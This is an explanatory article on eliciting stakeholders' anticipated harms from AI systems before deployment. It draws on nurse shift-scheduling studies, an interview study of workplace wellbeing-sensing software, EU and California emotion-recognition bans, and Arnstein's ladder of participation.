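# Asking affected people about the harms of an AI system before deployment: interviews, workshops and their limits

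## What it means to ask people about harms in advance

Before an AI system is deployed, an organisation or research team can ask the people it will affect what benefits and harms they expect. Researchers usually do this through interviews and group sessions, often with no more than a few dozen participants. Many cases come from workplaces, where software already does part of what managers used to do, such as allocating tasks. Researchers call this algorithmic management, and *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts its adoption at 90% in the United States and 79% across European countries.

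### One scheduling system, four positions

In *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling*, Gerlach, Renggli and colleagues (2025) asked nurses, nurse leaders and temporary staff in German-speaking Switzerland about using software to draw up nurses' shifts. They held four online group discussions in May and June 2024 with people who had not yet used such a system (21 according to the abstract, 22 according to the results section).

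The nurses knew how rosters affect their lives outside work. They spoke of childcare and of needing two consecutive days off to recover, which some employers did not always grant. They also knew how earlier reforms had turned out. One hospital had let staff schedule themselves, but the unpopular shifts still tended to fall to the same people. Each of these nurses is a worker data subject because the software would collect data about them and direct their work.

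Their managers knew other things that a schedule depends on. It has to cover qualifications, supervisory duties and last-minute absences, and planners keep much of what makes it work in their heads. In *Design and Appropriation of Computer-supported Self-scheduling Practices in Healthcare Shift Work*, Uhde, Laschke and Hassenzahl (2021) found that team leaders in a German retirement community with about 45 care workers would swap two people's morning and afternoon shifts in a finished plan because they knew what each of them preferred.

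A builder, meaning anyone who designs, researches, engineers or manages the product, knows what the software takes into account. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that forecasts care demand and staff absences for the next 30 days. A rule-based procedure then proposes changes to the plan, one shift at a time, to lower a penalty score for wrong staffing levels and broken scheduling rules. If the forecast shows too many nurses on an early shift, the procedure may suggest giving one of them the day off. Its inputs are the current plan, the forecasts and the scheduling rules, so it doesn't consider whether that nurse has already paid for childcare that day. The builders also knew which parts were mock-ups, because they had constructed the uncertainty ranges around the forecasts by hand. But they had to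 let nurses and planners try the prototype to learn that people often misread those ranges.

The remaining group is organizational governors, who are the executives, lawyers or personnel directors who decide whether and how the organisation uses the system. They know, or ought to know, whether the schedule will be a suggestion or an order, which is hard to tell from the software. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people who already worked with AI systems. One, a crew member at a chain with automated scheduling, said that someone now came in once a week to check whether staff were following the system. Even a firm policy leaves managers some discretion. Warehouse workers in *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) thought that their managers could strengthen or weaken an algorithm's influence on them, depending on how strictly the managers read its data.

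What people want from a system also depends on their position. In the German retirement community, care workers hoped that new scheduling software would give them more control over their shifts, while planners hoped it would save them time. In interviews by Lee and colleagues, another crew member wondered why one colleague was always at the bar and whether speed was the real reason. A supply chain analyst complained that workers who ignored such a system's output broke "everything for everyone else". A researcher who had interviewed only the analyst would have heard only about the harms caused by workers ignoring the system's output.

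### The basic terms

A stakeholder is a person or group that affects an AI system or is affected by it. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025), a method for anticipating harms, separates active stakeholders, who specify, build, deploy or operate a system, from passive stakeholders, who may feel its effects without helping to make or run it. Passive stakeholders are easy to leave out because nobody on the project has to deal with them.

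Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, define harm as the adverse lived experiences that result from a system's deployment and operation in the world, a definition that many later writers have borrowed. Read strictly, it means that a system nobody has deployed has not harmed anyone yet. An anticipated harm is therefore one that someone expects or thinks possible before the system is in use, and a realised harm is one that has occurred once it is in use. A Swiss home-care nurse described an anticipated harm in objecting that a computer "can't feel how someone's really doing". A crew member reported a realised harm when he told Lee and colleagues that automated scheduling had taken away the contact he used to have with managers and co-workers.

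Elicitation means drawing out people's expectations through questions, scenarios or group exercises. In a semi-structured interview the researcher covers fixed topics and is free to ask follow-up questions. A workshop brings several participants together to work through exercises or scenarios and respond to one another. A purposive sample consists of people whom the researchers chose for their role or experience, not at random. (The Swiss team worked with a looser kind, a convenience sample: eligible people who were within reach and willing.)

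Afterwards the researchers sort their transcripts or notes by giving passages labels, called codes. *Application of artificial intelligence in nursing practice*, a study of Jordanian nurses, uses the code "ethical concerns" for one nurse's worry about losing parts of the job to AI and about the handling of patient data. A theme is a pattern the researchers build from several codes.

### Why ask so early

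The usual argument for asking before deployment comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. His 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* describes what later writers call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow". Genus and Stirling quote his description in full in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

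The hospital is a small example of this. Before it signs a contract, it can add a rule that everyone gets two free days in a row with little more than a line in the specification. Three years later it will know which nurses the schedule wears out, but it may also have retrained its planners, let the old paper routines lapse and tied its payroll to the software, which could make the rule harder to add.

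Asking people about harms in advance eases one side of the dilemma by providing some information earlier. That information consists of expectations, and it helps only if somebody can still act on it. Collingridge put much of his effort into the other side of the dilemma. Genus and Stirling recount that he wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could correct. They also report the criticism that public engagement exercises stay marginal while the key commitments are made elsewhere, often earlier. The same criticism applies to a workshop held after the system has been purchased.

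The practice has two roots. One is technology assessment, policy research into the consequences of new technologies, which developed in the United States in the 1960s around subjects such as supersonic transport and pollution. The other is Scandinavian participatory design, which began with trade unions. Bauhaus Dessau, a German design foundation, dates the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union's project with computer researchers to 1971–73 and a Swedish successor, DEMOS, to 1975–79.

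In *Scandinavian Design*, Ehn describes the Swedish work he took part in. He and his colleagues rejected the idea that conflicts in a firm are misunderstandings that good analysis can clear up, and they deliberately sided with the workers. The unions had some backing from a 1975 Norwegian agreement, which let them appoint "data shop stewards", and a 1977 Swedish law, which made employers negotiate before major changes in production but left the decision to the employer if talks failed.

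The UTOPIA project faced the problem of describing a technology that did not exist yet. The Nordic graphic workers' unions initiated the project, which started in 1981, according to Sjögren and Sundblad in *Co-operative Design*. *Bringing Design to Software* describes how the designers had workers act out scenarios with crude mock-ups to get a feel for what their jobs might be like with the new equipment. Researchers today use similar methods, often without union bargaining power behind them. What the Swiss nurses told researchers, for example, did not bind any employer.

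### Five classes of harm

People describe harms in their own words, so a researcher who wants to compare their answers needs a common scheme for sorting them. Researchers often use the taxonomy of Shelby and colleagues, who reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and grouped the harms they found into five classes.

| Class | What it covers | What it could look like in shift scheduling |
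|---|---|---|
| Allocative | Loss of opportunities or money that falls on disadvantaged groups | Staff who cannot work late, most of them mothers, get fewer of the better-paid shifts |
| Quality-of-service | Worse performance for some social groups than for others | A voice assistant for swapping shifts mishears nurses with a foreign accent, who must repeat themselves |
| Interpersonal | Damage to relations between people, or to someone's control, privacy, safety or health | A manager infers a nurse's pregnancy from the absence data that the software collects |
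| Representational | Beliefs about social groups that stereotype, demean or erase them | A dashboard marks part-time staff, mostly women, as "low commitment" |
| Social-system | Large-scale effects on knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Hospitals across a country automate planning, and nursing loses the skill |

Research cited by Shelby and colleagues supports the voice assistant example. It measured word error rates in automatic speech recognition of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. The types of harm also overlap. If the software gives fewer good shifts to the people it has marked as uncommitted, a representational harm has led to an allocative one. Shelby and colleagues found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the articles they coded.

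The scheme is an awkward fit for workplace research. Its allocative, quality-of-service and representational classes all concern harm to particular social groups. A schedule that denies every nurse two consecutive days off fits none of these and would count as an interpersonal harm, under lost control or diminished well-being. Deskilling and worse working conditions are classed as social-system harms, even though they may affect only one nurse on one ward. Many of the harms workers complain about therefore fall into two of the five classes, and counting harms per class does little to show which matter most.

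The taxonomy is also limited because Shelby and colleagues drew mainly on academic work with a largely Eurocentric outlook and left community advocacy for later research. They warn that any such list can "hinder practitioners' imagination" and draw attention away from harms it omits. That risk is greatest when a researcher shows participants the list before they have had a chance to speak.

### Conceivable, widespread, likely

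Studies of anticipated harm often conflate which harms are conceivable, how many people expect them, and how likely they are to happen.

An interview study can show which harms are conceivable, even with few participants. One nurse who explains how a schedule could be fair on paper and still ruin her recovery has established that the harm is possible and roughly how it would come about, whether or not ten colleagues agree with her. Proponents of anticipation claim little more than this. Genus and Stirling report that advocates of responsible innovation, a movement in research policy, take anticipation to mean exploring possibilities rather than making predictions. However, a harm that no participant mentions may still be real, because they may all lack the knowledge needed to think of it.

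Estimating prevalence, the share of a population that holds a view, takes evidence other than interviews and workshops. Renggli, Gerlach and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Nurse Preferences Into AI-Based Scheduling Systems*, reported that 13 of 21 participants (62%) in the Swiss group discussions saw potential for more efficiency and fairness, and 8 of 21 (38%) had concerns about reliability and the loss of human oversight. These percentages can't be generalized to Swiss nurses, because the participants were a convenience sample. Even in a random sample, 8 of 21 would be compatible with a true share from about 21% to 59%. In a group discussion, a person who says nothing about a risk may also simply agree with the last speaker. The two counts add up to 21, which suggests that each participant was counted on only one side, yet in the account by Gerlach and colleagues both nurses and leaders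 voiced hopes and reservations together. Finding out how many nurses worry about losing human oversight would require asking each nurse in a large random sample the same question separately.

Such a survey would still not show how likely the harm is. If 80% of nurses expect a scheduling system to treat them coldly, the survey has measured their expectations, which matter to anyone who hopes they will accept the system. The system might not treat them coldly, or it might do something worse that none of them thought of. Tantalaki and colleagues carefully describe the harms their method collects as those that people perceive as plausible consequences of a flaw in the system.

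Estimating how likely a harm is requires trials and observation of the system in use. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-order effects, such as whether a system's immediate output is accurate, from second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using it. Benchmarks, or standard tests of a model's output, measure first-order effects. Most of the harms that nurses worry about are second-order, and to study those, Schwartz and colleagues want methods that follow people using the technology in context. They see stakeholder engagement as a way to, among other things, reveal possible negative impacts before development and deployment, so that evaluators know what to look for.

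Some effects of a system appear only once people use it, as happened in the retirement community. Uhde and colleagues built the care workers a tablet app for planning their own shifts, which gave the workers the control they had hoped for, and followed its use for nine months. Workers who were cautious about their standing in the group, or who lived more spontaneously, used it less than the others.

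## One study from start to finish: software that senses workers' wellbeing

Passive sensing means collecting data about people in the background, without asking them anything. At work, the data might come from emails, phones or wearable devices, and software can use it to estimate how stressed a person is or how well they are coping with the job. Employers may prefer this to a questionnaire because workers don't have to stop working to fill one in or remember how they felt last week.

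By 2022 researchers had built many such systems, but they had mostly tested them in research settings, where managers weren't making decisions about bonuses. In *Sensing Wellbeing in the Workplace, Why and For Whom?*, Kawakami, Chowdhary and colleagues (2023) studied what people expected to happen once an employer used the software. Working at Microsoft Research, they interviewed 33 people from 12 organisations about four invented examples of such software.

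The study is a useful early model of the method because it included the people who would decide on the software and those who would build it, and described each step in enough detail for others to copy. However, the interviews took place before ChatGPT came out and before the European Union banned most emotion-reading software at work, so they are poor evidence about such software today.

### Choosing 33 people out of 198

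The team recruited participants over three weeks in June and July 2022. They posted on organisations' email lists, wrote to people on LinkedIn and asked contacts at several companies to pass on an interest form. The form asked about a person's role, time with the company, experience with AI and with leading others, and the size of the organisation. Of the 198 people who filled it in, the team invited a purposive sample, chosen so that their answers were as varied and balanced as possible. The researchers could pick only from people who had already shown an interest. Each of the 33 who took part received a $50 gift voucher.

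Eleven participants were organizational governors, most of them from personnel or legal departments. Eleven were builders, seven of whom had research in their job description. The other eleven were worker data subjects, in jobs such as sales, project management and consultancy. Kawakami and colleagues included the decision-makers because of an idea from anthropology called "studying up", which holds that researchers must also examine people with power to understand how a system disadvantages those with little. A personnel director can describe how a company would approve the software, a process a salesperson may never have seen.

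The team limited the study to information workers, whose jobs consist of handling information, usually on a computer. Privacy rules and restrictions from its ethics board also limited where it could recruit. Twenty-one participants were in the United States, five in Canada, four in India and three in the United Kingdom. None were in the European Union.

### Four stories with happy endings

If an interviewer asks about "wellbeing technology" without explaining it, one person may picture a meditation app and another a camera over the desk. The team expected news coverage of employee tracking to add to the confusion, and some participants might never have heard of passive sensing.

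They therefore drew four storyboards, short sequences of drawings that show a system in use. To find realistic plots, they went through 31 research papers, kept 19 and sorted them into four topics: work patterns and schedules, email notifications and focused work, emotions and social interactions, and productivity and job fit. Each storyboard has four panels: a worker has a problem, software collects data, the software does something about the problem, and things get better.

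The drawings also include managers and colleagues. A participant could therefore react to a boss seeing the data without a boss in the room, whose presence would make an honest reaction harder to get. For the worker data subjects, the researchers gave the character in the drawings the participant's name.

All four stories ended well because they came from papers that presented the technology as a solution. The team also deliberately left out some details, such as how accurately the software detects overtime, so that participants could notice the gap and ask about it. A participant who brings up accuracy unprompted shows that it matters to them. But participants who don't ask may each assume a different answer. Two people may object to the software with different levels of accuracy in mind, and the transcript may not show it.

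Participants saw the storyboards in random order, since people tend to judge a story partly by the one before it.

### An hour of questions

Each interview was a 60-minute video call, which left less than 15 minutes for each storyboard. The interviewer first asked whether the participant could relate to the story and what their immediate reaction was, then asked whether anything about it worried them.

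Participants who could not think of a concern saw a list of potential harms that the team had compiled from earlier research and its own brainstorming. The interviewer explained that these harms might not happen. Holding the list back until a participant ran out of concerns was sensible because it lets researchers separate volunteered harms, which a participant names unaided, from prompted harms, which a participant names only after seeing a list or an example. However, the published findings do not mark which harms were volunteered and which were prompted, so readers can't tell them apart.

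Governors and builders are also employees whose data the software could collect. For parts of the interview, the researchers asked them to "switch hats" and answer as workers, to bring out a wider range of concerns.

Each group then got a different question about remedies. Workers said what they would change in the storyboard to feel less concerned. Builders imagined they were designing the product. Governors imagined a product team pitching the idea to them, and they also suggested remedies that a product team could not provide, such as company policies. Each question resembles a decision that the group might face at work.

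The interviewers left questions about whether participants would want the technology in their own workplace until last, and asked them only if there was time. So the study can list hopes and fears, but it can't establish how many of the 33 wanted the software. The team had tested its questions beforehand on one person from personnel and two builders, but on nobody from the worker group.

The interviews produced more than 33 hours of recordings. At least one researcher, usually the interviewer, coded each transcript, and the team then grouped the codes into broader and broader themes. In the first round they ignored which group each speaker belonged to, so that they would not read a lawyer's remark differently from a salesperson's. They then compared the groups with each other and the storyboards with each other, and found no notable difference between the storyboards.

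### What the participants expected

Kawakami and colleagues sorted the benefits and harms by whether they would appear across the organisation, between people, or in one person's working life. They paraphrased remarks to protect participants' identities, so the quotations below are close to what people said but not verbatim.

Participants hoped the data would help the organisation by exposing problems that a single employee can't prove. A personnel department could spot a pattern across the whole company and deal with its cause. If everyone on a team works overtime, the manager could use the data as evidence when requesting another post. One builder thought senior leaders could use the data to check on managers by comparing the rewards managers hand out with how productive their staff are.

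Participants feared what else a company might do with the same data. They expected employers to put profit first, and some thought that companies would use the software to improve their public image. One governor called the apps "palliative care to make people feel better about the situation" and wanted companies to look at the underlying causes. A builder worried that records of working hours would help an employer find people who used work devices for private purposes, and that those people could lose their jobs.

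Anonymous data did not reassure everyone either. The governor who spoke of palliative care pointed out that some women feel unproductive for a few days a month because of their periods. An analyst who saw the pattern could conclude that women are less productive than men or care less about their jobs. Removing names would not prevent this, because the false conclusion is about women as a group. Other participants expected people to write more guardedly once they knew that software was analysing their messages, which could make it harder to speak openly with a manager.

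Governors and builders often looked to company culture to prevent misuse where the law did not. One governor from a legal department described a "creepiness factor", which sets in when an employer becomes more than an employer. Other governors noted that culture is weak protection because it can change quickly under new leaders. Written policy is also weak protection, since the employer writes it and will probably favour itself.

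In relationships between people, workers' hopes and fears both centred on managers. One worker came from a culture where it was shameful to raise such problems with a manager, and thought an app could start the conversation because "half the battle is bringing up the issue". But the manager who is supposed to help also judges the worker's performance. A salesperson imagined a manager who sees a heavy workload in the data and withholds a new project that the worker badly wanted. A marketing consultant imagined one who gives the biggest bonus to whoever was online longest, without asking whether that person had been chatting on Facebook. The first manager takes long hours as a sign of overload and the second takes them as a sign of dedication, and neither could tell from the hours alone which interpretation is right.

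Participants also thought that colleagues would start comparing their hours. One feared that leaked data about emotions could damage the image a person wants to present at work, and so reduce their chance of promotion.

For individuals, the main hope was that the software would warn them in time. A project manager recalled burning out after taking on too many projects to prove a point, and then working through typhoid, and thought that technology might have helped. Judging by the participant labels, the same person also rejected the technology as a breach of the company's commitment to privacy, so this participant could not be counted simply as a supporter or an opponent.

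Many of the harms at this level came from advice that ignores a person's circumstances. The marketing consultant noted that tiredness can come from illness, boredom or a teething baby, and that tips for more energy are unlikely to help with any of them. A builder described women in India who stay late at the office to avoid trouble at home, and an app that detected their overtime might recommend going home.

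People also disliked the idea of software contradicting them about how they were doing. One builder imagined doing a good job and still getting a message about possible struggles at work, and said "it feels like I'm being gaslit by this technology".

### Where the groups differed

| Group | What it stressed |
|---|---|
| Organizational governors | Problems of regulation, whether the technology would work, and missing safeguards against misuse; some trusted company culture to regulate its use |
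| Builders | Whether the technology would work, surveillance and privacy breaches, and missing safeguards; some thought company culture could guide what is appropriate |
| Worker data subjects | How colleagues would see them, tensions within the team, and surveillance or misjudgement by managers; some were torn about sharing more data to make the technology better |

The governors and builders talked mostly about rules and systems, while the workers talked about particular people they see every day. All three groups worried about software that infers an emotional state the person doesn't recognise. They wanted managers to be trained in what the data leaves out before using it. They also preferred an app that puts people in touch with a human to one that gives advice itself.

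The shared concerns are easier to trust than the differences between the groups. Only governors were asked about remedies outside the product, so they were likely to talk about policy. Builders and governors also spoke partly as workers, and the builder who felt "gaslit" was clearly speaking as an employee. With only 11 people in each group, a concern can also be missing from one of them by chance.

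### Strengths and weaknesses of the design

The sample was varied in some ways, but 29 of the 33 participants worked in organisations with more than 10,000 employees. The other four fell into three other size bands, so the 29 must have come from eight or nine large organisations. The team withheld the organisations' names to protect participants, and readers can't tell whether most of the 29 shared one employer.

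People in small firms might have other worries. Data about a team of six is hard to make anonymous, and there may be no personnel department to complain to. The study also covered only information workers, and Kawakami and colleagues say they can't generalise to other kinds of work. A call-centre agent or a warehouse worker, for example, often has less freedom to ignore such software than a strategy consultant does.

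The worker group also mixed managers with rank-and-file staff, because the software would collect managers' data too. But many of the harms in the study consist of managers misreading or misusing data about the people below them, and managers may be less likely to think of those harms or less willing to mention them. The published results don't separate managers' answers from those of other staff, so it is unclear whose fears the group's answers represent. A better design would have put managers in their own group, or at least reported their answers separately.

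The effect of the happy endings is harder to judge, but they may have made participants more hopeful than a neutral story would have. If so, the study is more likely to have overstated the benefits than the harms, because anyone who raised a harm had to argue against the story. The list of potential harms had the opposite effect, because it suggested harms to participants who hadn't thought of any.

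Kawakami and colleagues also note that some participants may have taken the study for a product test and been too positive about the technology, even though they had been told what the study was for. They acknowledge that random order does not fully remove the effect of showing several storyboards, because some people judged each one against the last. Participants might have held back criticism because they were talking about their own workplaces, so the researchers promised anonymity and offered to delete recorded material on request, though nobody asked for this.

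The study's most important limit is that it covers only anticipated harms. The team recommended that later researchers study real deployments to see how the software affects an organisation and the people in it. Other researchers have used larger surveys about similar software to find out how common such fears are.

### What has happened since

Some of the same researchers soon wrote a case study of a system in use, a workplace program that offers emotional support at the moment a person seems to need it (Suh, Saha and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Successful Deployment of Wellbeing Sensing Technologies*). They found that people's interests and expectations clashed in five areas: boundary preferences, data ownership, values and incentives, definitions of wellbeing, and power. Most of these had come up in the interviews, which gives some support to what the 33 participants expected, though the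 support isn't independent because the two teams overlap. Several members of the original team also ran focus groups on consent, reported in *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent To Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?* (Chowdhary, Kawakami and colleagues, 2023).

One governor in the study guessed that European employers should probably avoid such software because of stricter legislation. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has, since 2 February 2025, prohibited companies from selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons.

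Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies only to emotions inferred from biometric data. It adds that emotion recognition systems outside the ban count as high-risk, a category the Act allows but regulates strictly. *Forbudt brug af AI*, from Denmark's digital agency (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), gives voice and facial expressions as examples of biometric data and does not treat physical states such as tiredness or pain as emotions.

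An app that detects sadness in a worker's voice therefore falls under the ban, while one that only counts overtime seems to fall outside it. The Act's definition of biometric data, quoted in Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, includes behavioural characteristics, which makes typing patterns a harder case. Of the four storyboards, the one about emotions and social interactions is the most likely to fall under the ban, though that would depend on the data. Much workplace monitoring may fall outside the Act altogether because it doesn't use AI, as Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports from an OECD survey.

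The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but kept this prohibition. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices. These concern AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, and child sexual abuse material (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The amendments also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, in many cases by 16 months, so those duties will apply later to emotion recognition that the ban does not cover.

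California passed a similar law, AB 1883, on 30 September 2026. In *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work*, Santiago (2026) writes that the bill bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to infer or predict employees' emotional states or to collect data from their nervous systems. Penalties run up to $500 per violation, and some defence and aerospace work is exempt. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes the ban as covering predictions that use biometric data, which would make it closer to the European ban.

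### Why a ban does not show that the harms occurred

Legislators can ban a practice because they consider it too risky, without first counting the people it has hurt. Recital 44 of the Act justifies its ban this way, citing the technology's "limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability" (quoted in Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, 2025). The Danish agency adds that such use can lead to surveillance and discrimination. A California State Assembly committee analysis called inferring workers' emotional states, among other practices, "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". These may be good reasons for a ban, but they don't document harm to particular workers.

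The law is not an independent check on the interviews either, because the lawmakers and the researchers may have read the same literature. Kawakami and colleagues cited scholars who had criticised emotion detection for relying on doubtful categories and ignoring cultural differences, and Recital 44 contains much the same criticism.

A ban can make it harder to find out whether the fears were justified, because where employers obey it, nobody can observe what the software would have done to their staff. If few harms turn up in Europe over the next few years, the law may have prevented them, or the participants may have been too pessimistic.

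Not everyone seems to be obeying the ban, however. *EU AI Act Shock* (Scott, 2026), a trade-press opinion piece, claims that vendors still sell "agent wellbeing" dashboards that read call-centre workers' emotions from their voices. In September 2026, Denmark finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). But to find a violation, an inspector only has to establish that a firm uses a prohibited system, not that the system has hurt anyone.

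Evidence of realised harm has to come from workplaces that have used such software. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, mentions Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' phone calls at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente. Pillion has struggled with software that scores her empathy, because she has a hoarse voice. That software is not a wellbeing app, but her problem is close to the one all three groups had described, in which software produces an assessment of a person that the person knows is wrong. Her account shows that this can happen to a worker, but finding out how often it does would require comparing many of her colleagues' scores with what they and their patients thought of the calls.

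## Deciding what the answers can change

Kawakami and colleagues invented the four wellbeing apps they showed participants, so no participant's answer could stop or change one. This is acceptable in research if participants know it. Staff who are asked about a system their company plans to buy will assume that their answers can make a difference, so before asking, the organisers need to work out what the answers can still change.

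The biggest choice is whether to deploy the system. If the organisation has already decided to deploy it, affected people may still influence the design, such as which data the software collects and what it optimises. They may also influence the rules for using it, such as whether a nurse may refuse a proposed shift and which managers can see the absence data.

Different people control these choices, and some can be changed later than others. For example, the board of a private hospital in Germany can turn down shift-scheduling software until it signs the contract. The vendor controls most of the design, and a single customer may not be able to change much beyond the settings. The head of nursing writes the rules of use and can revise them after the launch. If the hospital holds a workshop a month after signing, nurses can still influence the rules and perhaps the settings, but they can no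 longer persuade the board to reject the software and keep the old rosters.

Participants should know which choices are open before they answer, because people adjust their requests to what they think they can get. Arnstein's *Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) gives an example from anti-poverty programmes in the United States, where survey after survey found that poor housewives most wanted small playgrounds for their children. Most of the women had answered without knowing their options, and assumed that a modest request had the best chance. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, a nurse who believes the purchase of an AI system is final may suggest better notifications and keep her main objection to herself.

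The organisers also have to decide what they will report back to participants. A good report lists each concern, what the organisation decided about it, who decided and why. Without one, people have little reason to take part again. Arnstein quotes a woman from a heavily surveyed neighbourhood who complained that "nothing ever happens with those damned questions", except that the interviewer got $3 an hour and she didn't get her washing done.

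### A short test for a proposed study

Anyone invited to take part in a study, or to pay for one, can put these questions to the organisers:

1. Could any answer stop or delay the system? If so, the organisers should be able to describe one.
2. Who can act on the answers, and has that person agreed to read them before a fixed date?
3. What has the organisation already signed, paid for or announced?
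4. Can participants argue for an alternative that doesn't use AI?
5. What will participants hear back, and when?
6. Can the organisation that commissioned the study change or withhold the findings?

The second question helps identify a common problem. If the findings go to a project team whose job is to introduce the software, they may never reach the board, which alone could cancel it.

A study that fails the first question can still be worth doing. The group discussions with Swiss nurses would fail it, but they were research, so no decision had to depend on them. A hospital that has already signed its contract can also learn a lot from its nurses. Its invitation should then ask for advice on how to use the software, not whether the nurses want it.

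### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein's article is best known for its ladder, which ranks forms of participation by how much power people have over the result. She equated citizen participation with citizen power. Her examples came from urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, where officials often claimed that residents had participated. The ladder has eight rungs in three groups, and the table adds examples from the imagined hospital.

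| Rung | Group | What it could look like in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Management appoints a few nurses to a panel so that it can claim staff support |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Nurses who object have to attend a course on coping with change |
| 3. Informing | Tokenism | An email announces that software will draw up the rosters from March |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Researchers interview nurses, and management may ignore the results |
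| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Two nurses join a project committee on which managers hold the majority |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Management and staff representatives negotiate, and both must agree before the launch |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Nurses hold most of the seats on the committee that decides |
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Nurses run the scheduling and choose the software, or choose to have none |

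Most interview studies and workshops about anticipated harms are consultation, which is the fourth rung. Shared control begins at the sixth. The rung for co-design, in which participants and designers work out a design together, depends on who makes the final decision. Even months of co-design stay on the fourth or fifth rung if managers can discard whatever the nurses and designers produce, but the same work reaches the sixth if the hospital cannot launch the software without the nurses' agreement.

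Arnstein meant the ladder to be provocative and acknowledged that it was a simplification. She wrote that the real world might have 150 rungs with less distinct boundaries, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. In the hospital, a committee with a majority of nurses could still outvote the few nurses who work only nights. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles to reaching higher rungs, which for Arnstein included paternalism among the powerful and a lack of organisation and knowledge among the powerless.

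### How much say people get in practice

Researchers who try to involve people in AI design mostly consult them. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 people who had written such papers. Their scale is shorter than Arnstein's and has four modes: consulting people, including them in deliberations, collaborating with them on designs, and letting them own the process. They assessed where each project fell on this scale in its reasons for involving people, what it left open to them, who took part and the methods it used.

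All 80 teams let participants shape the user interface. Only eight involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose, and only eight let them contribute to the underlying model, such as the features it uses or the threshold at which it classifies a case. Participants could not rule out AI in any of the projects.

Project leads also picked the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In 68 projects, the team drew out participants' preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and storyboards, and 57 of those teams met their participants only once. No team involved people early on in deciding how the participation should work.

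Delgado and colleagues found that nobody could rule out AI, but they had searched for papers that describe the design of an AI system. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, its paper would probably not have turned up in the search. The finding shows that these teams had already settled on AI, but not how often affected people stop a system elsewhere.

Gautam (2024), in *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism*, objects to that starting point. When participants can only improve an AI system, Gautam argues, the claims made for AI go unchecked. Participants should also explore solutions without AI, which would help to separate the needs that require AI from those that don't. (Gautam puts the number of projects that let people set the scope at ten, perhaps because Delgado and colleagues also give their figure as 10%.)

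The researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed often wanted to do more, but said they were limited by short timelines, uncertain funding and targets set by management. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours." To save time, some teams had stand-ins answer in place of the people affected.

Most of those interviewees worked in universities, so we can't learn much about companies from them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what commercial developers do with the aims set out in responsible AI guidance from non-commercial organisations, so they left out guidance written by companies. They first analysed 56 documents from 29 organisations: eleven bodies with mixed membership (such as the Partnership on AI), eight intergovernmental organisations, four civil society groups and six government bodies.

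The documents promised five benefits from involving stakeholders. After studying practitioners, Kallina and colleagues estimated how far current practice could deliver each one.

| Promised benefit | Organisations promising it (of 29) | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out decision power more evenly | 26 | Very low |
| Understanding the setting in which the system will work | 26 | Medium, with limited scope |
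| Anticipating risks better | 22 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Increasing public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Making public scrutiny and monitoring possible | 15 | Low, with limited scope |

"Limited scope" means that the benefit reaches mainly the people who matter commercially. This seriously restricts risk anticipation, because developers who listen only to customers and users will hear mostly about risks to those groups.

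The estimates come from an online survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with 10 of them. Survey participants answered most questions about one system they had worked on, so that they would report what they had done rather than what they thought best. When asked why they involved stakeholders, 58% said they wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, 52% to understand their concerns, 48% to improve usability and 41% to meet customers' expectations better. Only 28% chose legal requirements, but those who did ranked them second among their reasons. Increasing public trust was a reason for 14%, and giving agency to the people affected was a reason for 11%.

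Practitioners mostly involved typical end users (58%) and domain experts (23%). Although 32% of participants said their system affected people who don't use it, only 11% involved any of those people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Practitioners were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it.

They also tended to ask late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which usually take place after a team has fixed the system's purpose and main features. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective together with its intended users or other people it would affect. Nearly all said that their own management or a customer's had set it. One was under pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

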